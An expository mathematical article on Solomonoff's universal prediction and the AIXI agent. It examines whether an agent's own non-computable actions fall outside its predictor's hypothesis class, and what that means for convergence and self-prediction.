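# Can a universal agent learn to predict its own future? Non-computable actions and the convergence of universal prediction

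## Background: universal prediction and agents that write part of their own data

Universal prediction, a field between probability theory and theoretical computer science, studies how to forecast a sequence of symbols when the forecaster knows only that some computer program could simulate the source. Ray Solomonoff founded the field in the 1960s. His predictor considers every program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and forecasts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Nobody can run it exactly, since it needs unlimited computation, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The central theorem is that on data from any computable source, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities and the total error is finite.

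From about 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and others built agents on top of this predictor. Such an agent uses forecasts to choose actions, and its actions then enter the record from which it makes its next forecasts. The convergence theorem requires the whole record to come from a computable source. The world may well be computable, but the agent chooses its actions by optimising over the output of a predictor that no program can compute, so its choices may follow no computable rule. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state that AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses, so its history comes from a process outside the hypothesis class. The predictor may therefore have no guarantee of converging on the record that the agent helps produce.

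How bad this is depends on what exactly the agent has to forecast, and on how the predictor treats the actions.

### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and the environment interact in cycles. In cycle t the agent emits an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The alternating record a1 e1 a2 e2 ... is the history. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the loop as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and outgoing network packets, its observations are sensor data, and its reward comes from a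 human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

Two rules govern the loop. A policy π gives the probability of the next action from the history so far. An environment μ gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. Multiplying them in turn yields the probability of a whole history:

π(a1) · μ(e1 | a1) · π(a2 | a1 e1) · μ(e2 | a1 e1 a2) · ...

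Suppose an environment echoes each action back as the percept, and a policy picks 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, regardless of the history. The history 1 1 0 0 (action 1, percept 1, action 0, percept 0) then has probability 2/3 · 1 · 1/3 · 1 = 2/9. A history has probability zero if any percept in it differs from the action just before.

This joint law is a probability law over strings, so one can apply an ordinary sequence predictor to the history without tracking which symbols were actions. But both the policy and the environment affect how hard the law is to predict. If the policy in the echo example is deterministic and non-computable, the joint law puts probability 1 on a single non-computable sequence, even though the environment is very simple.

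Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true source is among the learner's hypotheses. Leike assumes this for the environment by requiring it to belong to a known countable class, which may be as large as the class of all computable environments. The assumption is mild, since that class covers more or less everything physics describes. However, the agent's policy is not automatically among the learner's hypotheses.

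### Levels of computability

Programs can approximate some functions that they cannot compute, so we need finer distinctions than computable and non-computable. The grades of approximation below follow Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

A function is computable if some program, given any input and any tolerance, halts with a value within that tolerance of the function's true value. The probability that a fair coin lands heads n times in a row is computable, and so is the square root of 2.

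A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below with values that only rise, though we may not know how much further they will rise. The standard example is the halting function h, where h(p) is 1 if the program p eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program computes h, but a program can approximate h(p) from below by starting with the value 0, running p, and switching to 1 if p halts. While the value is 0, an observer cannot tell whether p will halt later or run forever.

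A function is limit computable if a program can produce values that converge to it, possibly going up and down on the way, with no known bound on the error. For example, suppose we want to know whether program p halts while program q runs forever. We start with the guess "no", switch to "yes" if p halts, and switch permanently to "no" if q halts. The guess changes at most twice before settling on the right answer, but a "yes" always remains open to revision. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program ran long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough. Equivalently, a function is limit computable if an ordinary machine could compute it with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts.

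A halting oracle does not settle every question. Suppose we want to know whether a program that prints symbols will go on printing forever. The oracle can determine, for any given n, whether the program will ever print an nth symbol. Searching through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will find where the printing stops, if it does. Otherwise the search never ends. So even a machine with the oracle can confirm only one of the two answers, and no ordinary program can make guesses that converge to the correct answer in every case. This question belongs to the next level of the arithmetical hierarchy, in which each level adds an oracle for the one below. Limit computability is the highest level at which an ordinary machine's guesses can always converge to the correct answer, so Leike and Hutter require any ideal model of learning to be at least limit computable.

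### Semimeasures and the universal distribution

Solomonoff's predictor uses the universal distribution M, which is defined using a universal machine that reads bits from an input tape, writes symbols on an output tape, and can never erase what it has written. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x when its input bits are fair coin flips. Equivalently, M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the minimal inputs, or programs, p that make the machine print x and possibly more. A given 10-bit program has a probability of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so short programs dominate the sum, but every program that fits the data contributes something.

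M is not quite a probability law, because some programs stop printing. A toy machine with three programs shows the effect. Program 0 prints 0s forever, program 10 prints 1s forever, and program 11 prints a single 0 and then runs forever without printing anything more. The output begins with 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, with 00 with probability 1/2, and with 01 with probability 0. The missing 1/4 is the probability of program 11, which never prints a second symbol. After a 0, the toy predictor gives probability 2/3 to another 0 and probability 0 to a 1. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that no further symbol comes.

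A semimeasure is a function ν that assigns each string a number such that the empty string gets at most 1 and ν(x) is at least ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every string x. If equality holds throughout, ν is an ordinary probability measure. Otherwise, the predictions for the next bit can add up to less than one. Normalisation rescales them at each step so that they add up to one, but the normalised M is no longer lower semicomputable.

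M is lower semicomputable because we can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−program length) to a running total each time one finishes printing x. The total never decreases, but we can't tell when it is complete, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print the rest of x.

There is a second way to write M, and it makes the hypotheses visible. Up to a constant factor, M is a weighted mixture

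M(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x), with w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)),

where ν runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each ν is one hypothesis about the source, and its weight halves with every extra bit of description.

This odd class of hypotheses is used instead of the natural choice, the computable probability measures, because no program can list those measures. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) explains that no program can decide which candidate programs always return an answer, or whether what they compute is a measure. A list would also lead to a contradiction. If a program did list all computable measures, we could mix them with computable weights to get a computable predictor Q that covers them all. We could then build a sequence by estimating Q's probability for the next bit to within 0.1 at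 each step and choosing a bit whose true probability under Q is at most 0.6. After 20 bits, Q would give the sequence a probability of less than one in 27,000, and this probability would keep shrinking towards zero. But a program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, and the measure that puts probability 1 on it should be on the list with some fixed positive weight. Q's probability for the sequence could then never fall below that weight, which contradicts its shrinking towards zero.

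The mathematician Leonid Levin solved this problem by enlarging the class. Every coin-flip machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from such a machine. Machines are easy to list, so the larger class can be listed too. The mixture over it, M, is therefore lower semicomputable and belongs to its own hypothesis class. Probability leaks because the larger class includes machines that may stop producing output.

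The argument against Q also limits what enlarging the hypothesis class further could achieve. Hutter's 2003 paper on computable priors examines 49 combinations of predictor and hypothesis class. No computable predictor covers all computable measures, meaning that it gives each one a fixed positive weight. Some limit computable predictor covers all lower semicomputable semimeasures, but none covers all limit computable measures. So if the hypotheses include all limit computable behaviour, an ordinary machine cannot approximate a predictor that covers them.

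### From dominance to convergence

The whole theory of convergence rests on one inequality. Since M is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least as large as any one of them. For every hypothesis μ in the class and every string x,

M(x) ≥ w · μ(x),

where w is the weight of μ. This property is dominance. However long the string, M never gives it less than a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source gives it.

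Log-loss scores a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On a string x, M's loss exceeds that of the true source μ by ln(μ(x)/M(x)), which by dominance is at most ln(1/w). This bound does not grow with the length of the string. With w = 2^(−K(μ)), it equals K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit in the description of the source.

A bound on total loss also bounds forecasting error because log-loss adds up over time. The expected excess loss is a sum of one term per step, each measuring how far M's forecast lies from the true probabilities. For binary data, Pinsker's inequality makes each term at least twice the squared difference between M's probability for the next bit and the true one. The expected squared differences, summed over the infinite future, therefore come to at most half of K(μ) · ln 2, plus a constant that depends on the choice of universal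 machine. This bound is Solomonoff's theorem, and it implies that M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, because an infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero.

If the source is deterministic and the true sequence is α, the error at step t is 1 minus the probability that M gave to the symbol α_t. Because 1 − z is never more than −ln z, the summed error is at most the total log-loss, which is at most ln(1/w). For example, suppose a mixture gives weight 1/4 to "all ones" and weight 3/4 to "fair coin", and the true sequence is all ones. The mixture's probability that the next symbol is 1 starts at 0.63, rises to 0.70, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.92, and approaches 1. The errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to about 1.19, which is below the bound of ln 4, or about 1.39.

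For M itself, if a 100-bit program generates a computable sequence, such as the digits of some simple constant, the weight is 2^(−100) and the summed error is at most 100 · ln 2, about 69, plus the machine-dependent constant. The number of wrong guesses is also bounded. If the predictor always guesses its most probable symbol, then each wrong guess means that the true symbol had probability of at most one half, so M's probability for the sequence at least halves. Dominance keeps this probability above roughly 2^(−100), so it can halve only about 100 times, and the predictor makes at most about 100 mistakes in total.

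The bound for a random source limits the expected cumulative error, so the error in a particular run could be larger. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) notes that a general inequality limits the cumulative error to ln(1/w)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and it proves a stronger bound. A result that Hutter cites in the 2007 paper is sharper still for one measure of distance. In that measure, the probability that the summed error exceeds ln(1/w) by c is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than one in 20,000 for c = 20.

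The other refinement concerns when the errors occur, since the theorem limits only their total. According to Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the error on a deterministic computable sequence is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. But Leike points out that convergence is slow in the sense that no computable rate holds at every step. At a position with a very short description, say t = 2^1000, a short program can reproduce the sequence up to that point and then stop or diverge from it, and M must assign some probability to that possibility.

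Every step of the derivation assumes that a single μ generates the entire string. If the percepts follow a simple rule but the actions between them follow none, the string as a whole may come from no source in the class. In that case there is no true μ to which dominance applies, and the derivation gives no bound on total loss for either the actions or the percepts, even if the percepts would have been easy to predict alone.

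The premise is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so the predictor may still succeed without it. Leike gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is a non-computable number. No hypothesis in M's class matches the coin exactly, but some come arbitrarily close, because the class contains a coin for every rational bias. M's next-step forecasts are therefore accurate except on a vanishing fraction of steps. The convergence proof does not cover an agent whose history lies outside the class, so whether its predictions converge is a separate mathematical problem.

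### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's proposal for combining this kind of prediction with planning. An agent that knew the true environment could calculate its best policy by averaging each action's total reward over the percepts that might follow, assuming it also takes the best action at every later step of its lifetime. AIXI does the same calculation but replaces the unknown environment with ξ^AI, a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable environments. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2005) describes an agent that considers every program that reproduces the percepts received so far when fed the actions taken so far. The agent weights each program by 2^(−length) and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights.

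Suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The left button gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one. The right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left.

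The environment mixture takes actions as inputs without assigning them probabilities, and it has its own convergence guarantee for percepts. M over whole histories predicts actions as well as percepts. This difference matters because every environment in AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, while Leike proved that AIXI, which chooses the actions, is not even limit computable.

### What "predicting its own future" can mean

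The phrase covers several tasks of very different difficulty, and a theorem about one of them seldom carries over to the others.

The future of a history contains both percepts and actions. In the echo environment, predicting the percept is trivial once the action is known, but the difficulty of predicting the action depends entirely on the policy. An agent can predict what the world will do next using only the probability of e_t given the history and a_t, but it also needs a forecast of a_t to predict its own behavior, such as what it will do next week or after a long exchange with another agent.

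Solomonoff's theorem as stated above concerns the next symbol, and a predictor can forecast each next symbol well without forecasting the whole future well. Laplace's rule for repeated trials is an example. After n ones in a row, the rule gives probability (n+1)/(n+2) to another one, which tends to 1 as n grows. It gives probability (n+1)/(n+k+1) to k more ones in a row. After a thousand ones, the probability of one more is about 0.999, but the probability of a million more is about 0.001. The probability that the ones continue forever is zero, however large n is.

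Predictors like M do better, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be the true law and Q the predictor, and suppose that every event to which Q gives probability zero also has probability zero under P. (This condition, called absolute continuity of P with respect to Q, follows from dominance but is weaker.) Then, with probability 1 under P, the two laws merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, given the history so far, shrinks to zero as the history grows. These events include statements about the whole infinite future, such as "a zero never occurs". Since M dominates every computable measure, it merges with each of them.

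The deterministic case again has a short proof, which Hutter gives in the 2007 paper. M's probability for the first n symbols of the true sequence never rises as n grows, and dominance gives it a positive lower bound, so it converges to some limit c > 0. The probability of the next stretch of the sequence, given what came before, is a ratio of two such probabilities, so it tends to c/c = 1 however long the stretch is. Laplace's rule fails here because its probability for n ones, 1/(n+1), tends to zero.

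An agent that plans needs predictions that extend further ahead, because an action's value depends on all the rewards that follow it. Leike shows that if the probabilities two laws give to every future event differ by at most some amount, their expected rewards also differ by at most that amount, with total discounted reward scaled from 0 to 1. Merging is therefore enough for correct valuations. When the agent discounts the future so steeply that only a bounded number of future steps matter, a weaker form of merging, over any fixed number of steps ahead, is enough.

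Finally, a forecast can concern what follows the actions the agent takes, or what would have followed other actions. Leike's theorem holds for any policy: if the predictor's law for histories under the policy merges with the true one, then the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for other policies. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 1/2, and the right one would always give 1. Under the agent's prior, however, the right button probably gives less than 1/2 and isn't worth trying, so the agent presses left forever. Its forecasts are excellent and its estimate of its own future reward is correct, but it never learns that it could have had twice as much, because its history contains no evidence about the right button. Exploration can supply this evidence only by changing which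 actions the agent takes, so that its history includes the results of pressing each button.

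## Why an agent's actions can lie outside its own hypotheses

An agent that plans with a universal predictor gets all its expectations from a mixture of lower semicomputable hypotheses. To choose an action, it divides the mixture's probabilities to get forecasts, then compares the values of actions to find the best one. Each step can make the result harder to compute, so the agent's actions can be harder to compute than any hypothesis in the mixture.

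### From M to its forecasts

When a program approximates M's probability for a string, its estimate only rises. A forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the program has to approximate both parts from below. Suppose it has so far found a probability of 0.20 for x and 0.10 for x1, so its estimate of the forecast is 0.5. If it then finds another 0.05 for x0, its estimate for x rises to 0.25 and its estimate of the forecast falls to 0.4. If it finds another 0.05 for x1, the estimate of the forecast returns to 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. These estimates converge because both parts converge and M(x) is never zero. The forecast is therefore limit computable, as are the forecasts of M_norm, which have the form M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)).

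No program can approximate M's forecasts from below. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, which also appears in the fullest study of these questions, by Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Suppose a program could produce lower bounds that rise towards M's forecasts and never fall. We could then search through longer and longer runs of ones until the lower bound for "the next symbol is 1" exceeded 1/2. The search must succeed, because continuing with ones forever would give a computable sequence, and M's forecasts converge on any such sequence. We then write a 0 and start a new run of ones. Repeating this forever also produces a computable sequence, so M's forecasts should converge on it too. But M gave a 1 a probability above 1/2 everywhere we wrote a 0, so it is badly wrong infinitely often, which is a contradiction.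 The proof requires lower bounds that never fall, because an estimate that merely converges could exceed 1/2 for a while and then drop back, and we would have written the 0 in the wrong place.

M_norm is not lower semicomputable even for whole strings. It is a true probability measure, so its probability for a string equals 1 minus the total for all other strings of the same length. If M_norm were lower semicomputable, lower bounds on the probabilities of those other strings would give an upper bound on the probability of the first, and M_norm would be computable. The argument against a computable universal predictor rules that out.

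### From forecasts to actions

The value of an action is the expected discounted reward that follows it if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total. Under AIXI's environment mixture, the value is therefore again a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below, so it is limit computable.

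Choosing the action with the highest value is harder than estimating the values. If left is worth 0.51 and right is worth 0.50, the estimates eventually become accurate enough that left stays ahead. But if both are worth exactly 0.50, the two estimates may keep switching order forever, in which case a program that always picks the higher one will never settle. The agent may use a fixed rule for ties, such as "prefer left", but it must then determine whether there is a tie. A machine with a halting oracle can confirm that two values differ by finding a gap that persists, but to confirm in the same way that they are equal, it would have to rule out smaller and smaller gaps without end.

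Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof by building an environment in which recognising a tie requires determining whether a program prints forever. In slightly simplified form, the environment signals a number n to the agent and secretly draws a number i, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The right button gives a reward of 1 forever. The left button does the same if program n ever prints an i-th symbol; otherwise the environment produces no further percepts. This environment is lower semicomputable, because a program can run program n and release the reward once the i-th symbol appears. If program n prints forever, both buttons have a value of exactly 1. If it stops printing after ten symbols, the left button has a value of 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999. An agent that prefers left in ties therefore presses left exactly when program n prints forever, and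 no limit computable procedure can determine that in every case.

The difficulty here depends on both the environment and the tie rule. An agent that broke ties by pressing right would always press right, and would be optimal without knowing anything about program n.

Allowing a small error removes the problem. A machine with a halting oracle can estimate every value to within a small tolerance and take the action with the highest estimate, without checking whether two values are equal, so its choices are limit computable. An agent is ε-optimal if its expected reward is always within ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. The margin ε may shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

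This result requires a change in the definition of AIXI. Hutter's original version for an unlimited lifetime adds up the rewards over histories of length m and then lets m grow. If the environment stops producing percepts, the history drops out of the sum, along with the rewards already collected. Suppose the action left gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while right gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses right. To apply that definition, the agent must determine which histories continue forever, which is the same kind of question as whether a program prints forever. Leike and Hutter therefore count each reward when it arrives, whether or not the history continues.

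The table gives their main results. "One level up" means computable with the oracle one level above the halting oracle, and "two levels up" means computable with the oracle two levels above it.

| Quantity or agent | What is possible | What Leike and Hutter rule out |
|---|---|---|
| M's probability for a string | lower semicomputable | computable |
| M's forecasts | limit computable | approximation from below or from above |
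| M_norm's probabilities and forecasts | limit computable | approximation from below or from above |
| AIXI, counting every reward | one level up | computable |
| The same agent within ε | limit computable | computable, for some universal machines |
| AIXI as first defined | two levels up | limit computable, for some universal machines |
| The same agent within ε | one level up | limit computable, for some universal machines |

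Leike and Hutter summarise these results as showing that AIXI is not limit computable by default. They prove this for the original definition with certain universal machines. For the revised definition, they prove only that some particular environments require more than limit computability, as in the example with two buttons. AIXI plans with a mixture of all environments, so an exact tie would require the contributions of all the other environments to balance as well, which is hard to arrange. The published bounds leave open whether exact AIXI under the revised definition is ever limit computable.

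Acting near-optimally can also require solving the halting problem. Leike and Hutter choose a universal machine that gives a large weight to one special environment, in which the agent presses one of two buttons after the environment signals n. Pressing left gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Pressing right gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. With their weights, the values of the two buttons always differ by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of the best value must press right exactly when program n halts.

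These agents are so hard to compute because they have to learn their environment. If an agent already knows the true environment, the environment never stops, and both the environment and the discounting are computable, then the agent's ε-optimal policy is computable. Its history then follows a computable law, which M can learn.

### Why AIXI is never computable

Exact AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could simulate it and give reward 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do. From the agent's first different action onward, the environment would give reward 1 forever. Let w be the weight of this environment in AIXI's mixture.

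AIXI gets no reward in this environment as long as it follows its own policy. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so AIXI's expected reward converges to zero. The environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight after updating is still at least w. Under this environment, a different action would give a reward of 1 forever, so a different action is always worth at least w in the mixture. Once AIXI's expected reward falls below w, its usual action is no longer the best one, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI always takes the best action. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose margin of error ε shrinks to zero. Such an agent can be limit computable but cannot be computable.

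A deterministic policy that is lower semicomputable is also computable. The policy gives probability 1 to one action and 0 to the others, so a program that approximates these probabilities from below can find the policy's action by running until one of them rises above zero. Since AIXI's policy is not computable, it is not lower semicomputable either.

### An agent that contradicts its predictor

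M_norm never learns to predict a simpler agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and an environment that always returns the same percept, so that its history can be treated as a sequence of actions. At each step the agent takes the action to which M_norm gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. Because the two probabilities add up to one, the action taken never has a probability above 1/2. After 100 steps M_norm has given the sequence a probability of at most 2^(−100), and its loss keeps growing by at least one bit per step. On a computable sequence its total loss would stay below a fixed bound. The agent's sequence is therefore not computable, and no universal predictor of this kind can learn every sequence definable from its own forecasts.

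The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. The argument that no computable predictor covers all computable measures has the same form. M seems to escape, since it belongs to its own hypothesis class. But only M's probabilities for whole strings are lower semicomputable. The contrary agent acts on the forecasts, which are harder to compute, so its behaviour falls outside the class even though M itself is inside. Sterkenburg notes that the construction can be repeated at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so a larger class of the same kind would not help. (Reflective oracles escape it by allowing random answers in borderline cases.)

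Even against this agent, M_norm's forecasts converge to 1/2, so in the long run it treats a fully deterministic agent as a fair coin and does not become confidently wrong. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture's total log-loss on any sequence exceeds that of each of its hypotheses by at most a constant. One of M's hypotheses is a fair coin, which loses exactly one bit per step. If that hypothesis has weight 2^(−10), M_norm loses at most n + 10 bits in n steps. It also loses at least one bit at every step, so its losses above one bit per step total at most 10 bits over the whole infinite future, which forces its forecasts to converge to 1/2. For example, a forecast that gave the coming action a probability of 0.4 or less would add at least 0.32 bits to that total, so this can happen at most 31 times.

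AIXI has no evident reason to behave like this. It would do so if the environment rewarded it for contradicting M_norm's forecasts, but such an environment would have to compute those forecasts, which no lower semicomputable environment can do. If one could, a program could compute the contrary sequence by trying both actions at each step and keeping the one the environment rewarded.

We could also make an agent computable by cutting off its calculations after a fixed time. M would then learn the agent's history in any computable environment. But the agent would be using a computable approximation to M instead of M itself. Sterkenburg points out that any computable rule for when to stop approximating yields a predictor that is not universal. The construction above gives a computable sequence that this predictor fails to learn.

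### The usual argument, step by step

People often infer from these results that a universal agent cannot predict its own behaviour. The inference has four steps:

1. The agent's policy is not lower semicomputable.
2. Therefore the law of its history is not one of M's hypotheses.
3. Therefore M does not dominate that law.
4. Therefore M fails to predict the history.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider "universes", each a single law that covers both an agent and its environment. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable universes is not itself lower semicomputable, so the universe it inhabits is not among its hypotheses. They conclude that this makes that universe harder for the agent to predict. Wyeth and Hutter observe that researchers have usually assumed such failures without proving them.

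To check the argument, we need to distinguish the policy, the law and the realised sequence. The policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The law gives the probabilities of the histories that the policy and the environment produce together. The realised sequence is the history that actually occurs. M's only input is the realised sequence, but Solomonoff's theorem is about the law, and the computability results for AIXI are about the policy.

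**A policy can be non-computable while the history is computable.** Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 1, the right button always gives 0, and the agent always judges left to be best. Its history is left, 1, left, 1 and so on. A very short program prints this history, so M soon predicts it almost perfectly. The agent's policy may still be non-computable, because it also covers what the agent would do if the environment signalled a number n and offered a bet on whether program n halts, which this environment never does. The agent could also try both buttons for the first thousand cycles before settling on left. A program can list those thousand actions by adding at most a thousand bits to its length, so M's total error may be larger but is still finite.

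A non-computable policy does make the law non-computable if the non-computable choices come after histories that have positive probability. If the law were one of M's hypotheses, it would be computable, since every lower semicomputable measure is. We could then compute the policy on every history that can occur by dividing the probability of the history followed by the action by the probability of the history alone. Suppose, for example, that the environment picks n by tossing coins and the agent then answers correctly whether program n halts. The law of this history is not computable, since we could use it to solve the halting problem.

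**A law outside the class can still be dominated.** Suppose the agent in this last example answers its one halting question and then only presses left. One of M's hypotheses is identical to the true law except that a coin toss replaces the agent's answer. That hypothesis gives every history at least half of its true probability. M gives every history a fixed fraction of what the hypothesis gives it, so M also dominates the true law, and the whole convergence theory applies. M loses about one bit because the answer is non-computable. With ten such questions, the half would become 2^(−10) and the loss would be about ten bits. Dominance can fail in this way only if the number of hard choices is unlimited.

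For a deterministic history, M dominates its law exactly when the sequence is computable. Solomonoff's theorem shows that M dominates the law if the sequence is computable. Conversely, if M dominates the law, then M's probabilities for longer and longer beginnings of the sequence fall towards some limit L greater than zero. Some beginning therefore has probability less than 1.1 L. At each greater length, only one continuation of it can have probability above 0.9 L, because two would together have more than 1.8 L, and continuations of the same length cannot together have more probability than the string they continue. That one continuation is always a beginning of the true sequence, since those probabilities never fall below L. Because M is lower semicomputable, a program can find these continuations one after another and so print the sequence.

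**An agent's action sequence can be non-computable even when the law generating it is easy to learn.** An agent that chooses every action by tossing a fair coin almost surely produces a non-computable sequence, because there are only countably many computable sequences and each has probability zero. But the law is computable, and M's forecasts converge to the true probability, 1/2. M still loses about one bit per step, as M_norm does against the contrary agent. Someone who knew M_norm's forecasts could predict every action of the contrary agent, but nobody can predict a fair coin. So we can't tell from a predictor's total loss alone whether it has failed to learn something.

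**Dominance can fail while prediction succeeds at almost every step.** Let the agent take action 0 at every step except steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At step 2^k it takes action 1 if program number k halts and action 0 otherwise. The sequence is not computable, because anyone who had it could solve the halting problem. It is also deterministic, so M does not dominate its law, and M's total loss grows without bound, though very slowly. One of M's hypotheses predicts a fair coin at the powers of 2 and a 0 everywhere else. The first million steps contain only 19 powers of 2, so this hypothesis loses 19 bits, and M loses at most 19 bits plus a constant. In n steps the loss is at most about log₂ n bits. Since the error at each step is at most the loss in natural units, the average error tends to zero.

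M does better still. If we know how many of the first 1,000 programs halt, we can find out which ones do by running them all until that many have halted, since the rest never will. A number up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a program can reproduce all 1,000 halting bits from a few dozen bits of data. M's loss on them is therefore at most a few dozen bits plus a constant, instead of 1,000. Even among the steps that are powers of 2, the fraction with a poor forecast tends to zero.

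A small average error is weaker than convergence and may be of little use to an agent. If the agent contradicted M_norm's predictions at the powers of 2 instead of answering halting questions there, the error at each of those steps would be at least one bit, but the average error over all steps would still go to zero. If most of the agent's rewards depended on those steps, good predictions everywhere else would hardly help it.

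The table compares the five agents. For a law, "class" means the set of M's hypotheses, and for a policy, it means the set of lower semicomputable policies.

| Agent | Policy outside the class | Law outside the class | Dominance fails | Prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds left best | yes | no | no | no |
| Tosses a fair coin | no | no | no | no |
| Answers one halting question | yes | yes | no | no |
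| Answers halting questions at steps 2, 4, 8, ... | yes | yes | yes | at a vanishing fraction of steps at most |
| Contradicts M_norm | yes | yes | yes | yes, the forecasts stay near 1/2 |

For exact AIXI, only the claim about the policy holds in general. Whether its law is outside the class depends on which histories the environment can produce. Whether dominance fails depends on how often the agent must make choices that no program can reproduce. Whether prediction fails depends on how well M's other hypotheses approximate those choices.

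### Does AIXI give itself probability zero?

No hypothesis in the class specifies AIXI's policy exactly, so no such hypothesis has any weight. In this sense, the common remark that AIXI gives probability zero to its own existence is correct. The environment mixture does not predict actions, so the question of whether the class contains the right hypothesis arises for actions only when we apply M to whole histories.

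M assigns positive probability to every finite history, because some program prints it. AIXI can therefore never take an action to which M had assigned probability zero. The argument about deterministic sequences shows that M assigns positive probability to an infinite history exactly when that history is computable. If AIXI ends up pressing left forever in a simple deterministic environment, its infinite history has positive probability under M, even though no hypothesis describes the whole policy.

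A probability of zero would not by itself mean poor prediction either. A fair coin gives probability zero to every infinite sequence, including the one it produces, and M predicts the coin as well as any predictor can. To know how well M would predict AIXI, we would need to know which actions AIXI takes in the environments it meets. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because they find it hard to prove anything useful about them otherwise. They leave open whether an agent that plans with M would ever produce the action sequences that make M fail.

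## Taking actions as given or as evidence

Nobody knows how well M would predict AIXI's actions, but an agent can plan without such predictions. It needs only the probability of the next percept, given the history and the action it is considering. One way to estimate this probability is to treat all actions as inputs, without predicting them. Another is to predict the whole history, including actions, and then condition on the action. The two methods can give very different forecasts from the same history, and only the first has a convergence guarantee that holds whatever the agent does.

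### Two predictors of the next percept

An environment gives probabilities to percepts once we have fixed the actions. Let ν(e1...et ‖ a1...at) be the probability that environment ν returns the percepts e1...et when the agent takes the actions a1...at. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which ν gives no probability. Such a function is a chronological semimeasure if its value for the empty history is at most 1 and if, for every next action a,

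Σ_e ν(e1...et e ‖ a1...at a) ≤ ν(e1...et ‖ a1...at).

The action *a* does not appear on the right-hand side, so it cannot change the probability of earlier percepts. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) requires equality, which means the environment never stops. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) calls the same kind of function an online semimeasure. In that paper, the predictor receives an input, forecasts its label, sees the true label and then receives the next input.

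In the echo environment, ν equals 1 for every history in which each percept repeats the action before it. With two possible actions there are 2^t such histories of t cycles, so the values add up to 2^t. A chronological semimeasure is therefore not a probability law over histories, but multiplying it by a policy gives one.

The environment mixture is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures:

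ξ^AI(e1...et ‖ a1...at) = Σ w_i · ν_i(e1...et ‖ a1...at).

The weights w_i are positive and add up to at most 1; for example, w_i can be 2^(−K(ν_i)). To forecast the next percept, we divide the mixture's value with that percept included by its value without it. The result is a weighted average of the environments' forecasts, where ν_i's current weight is proportional to w_i times the probability ν_i assigned to the percepts so far. Taking an action does not change these current weights.

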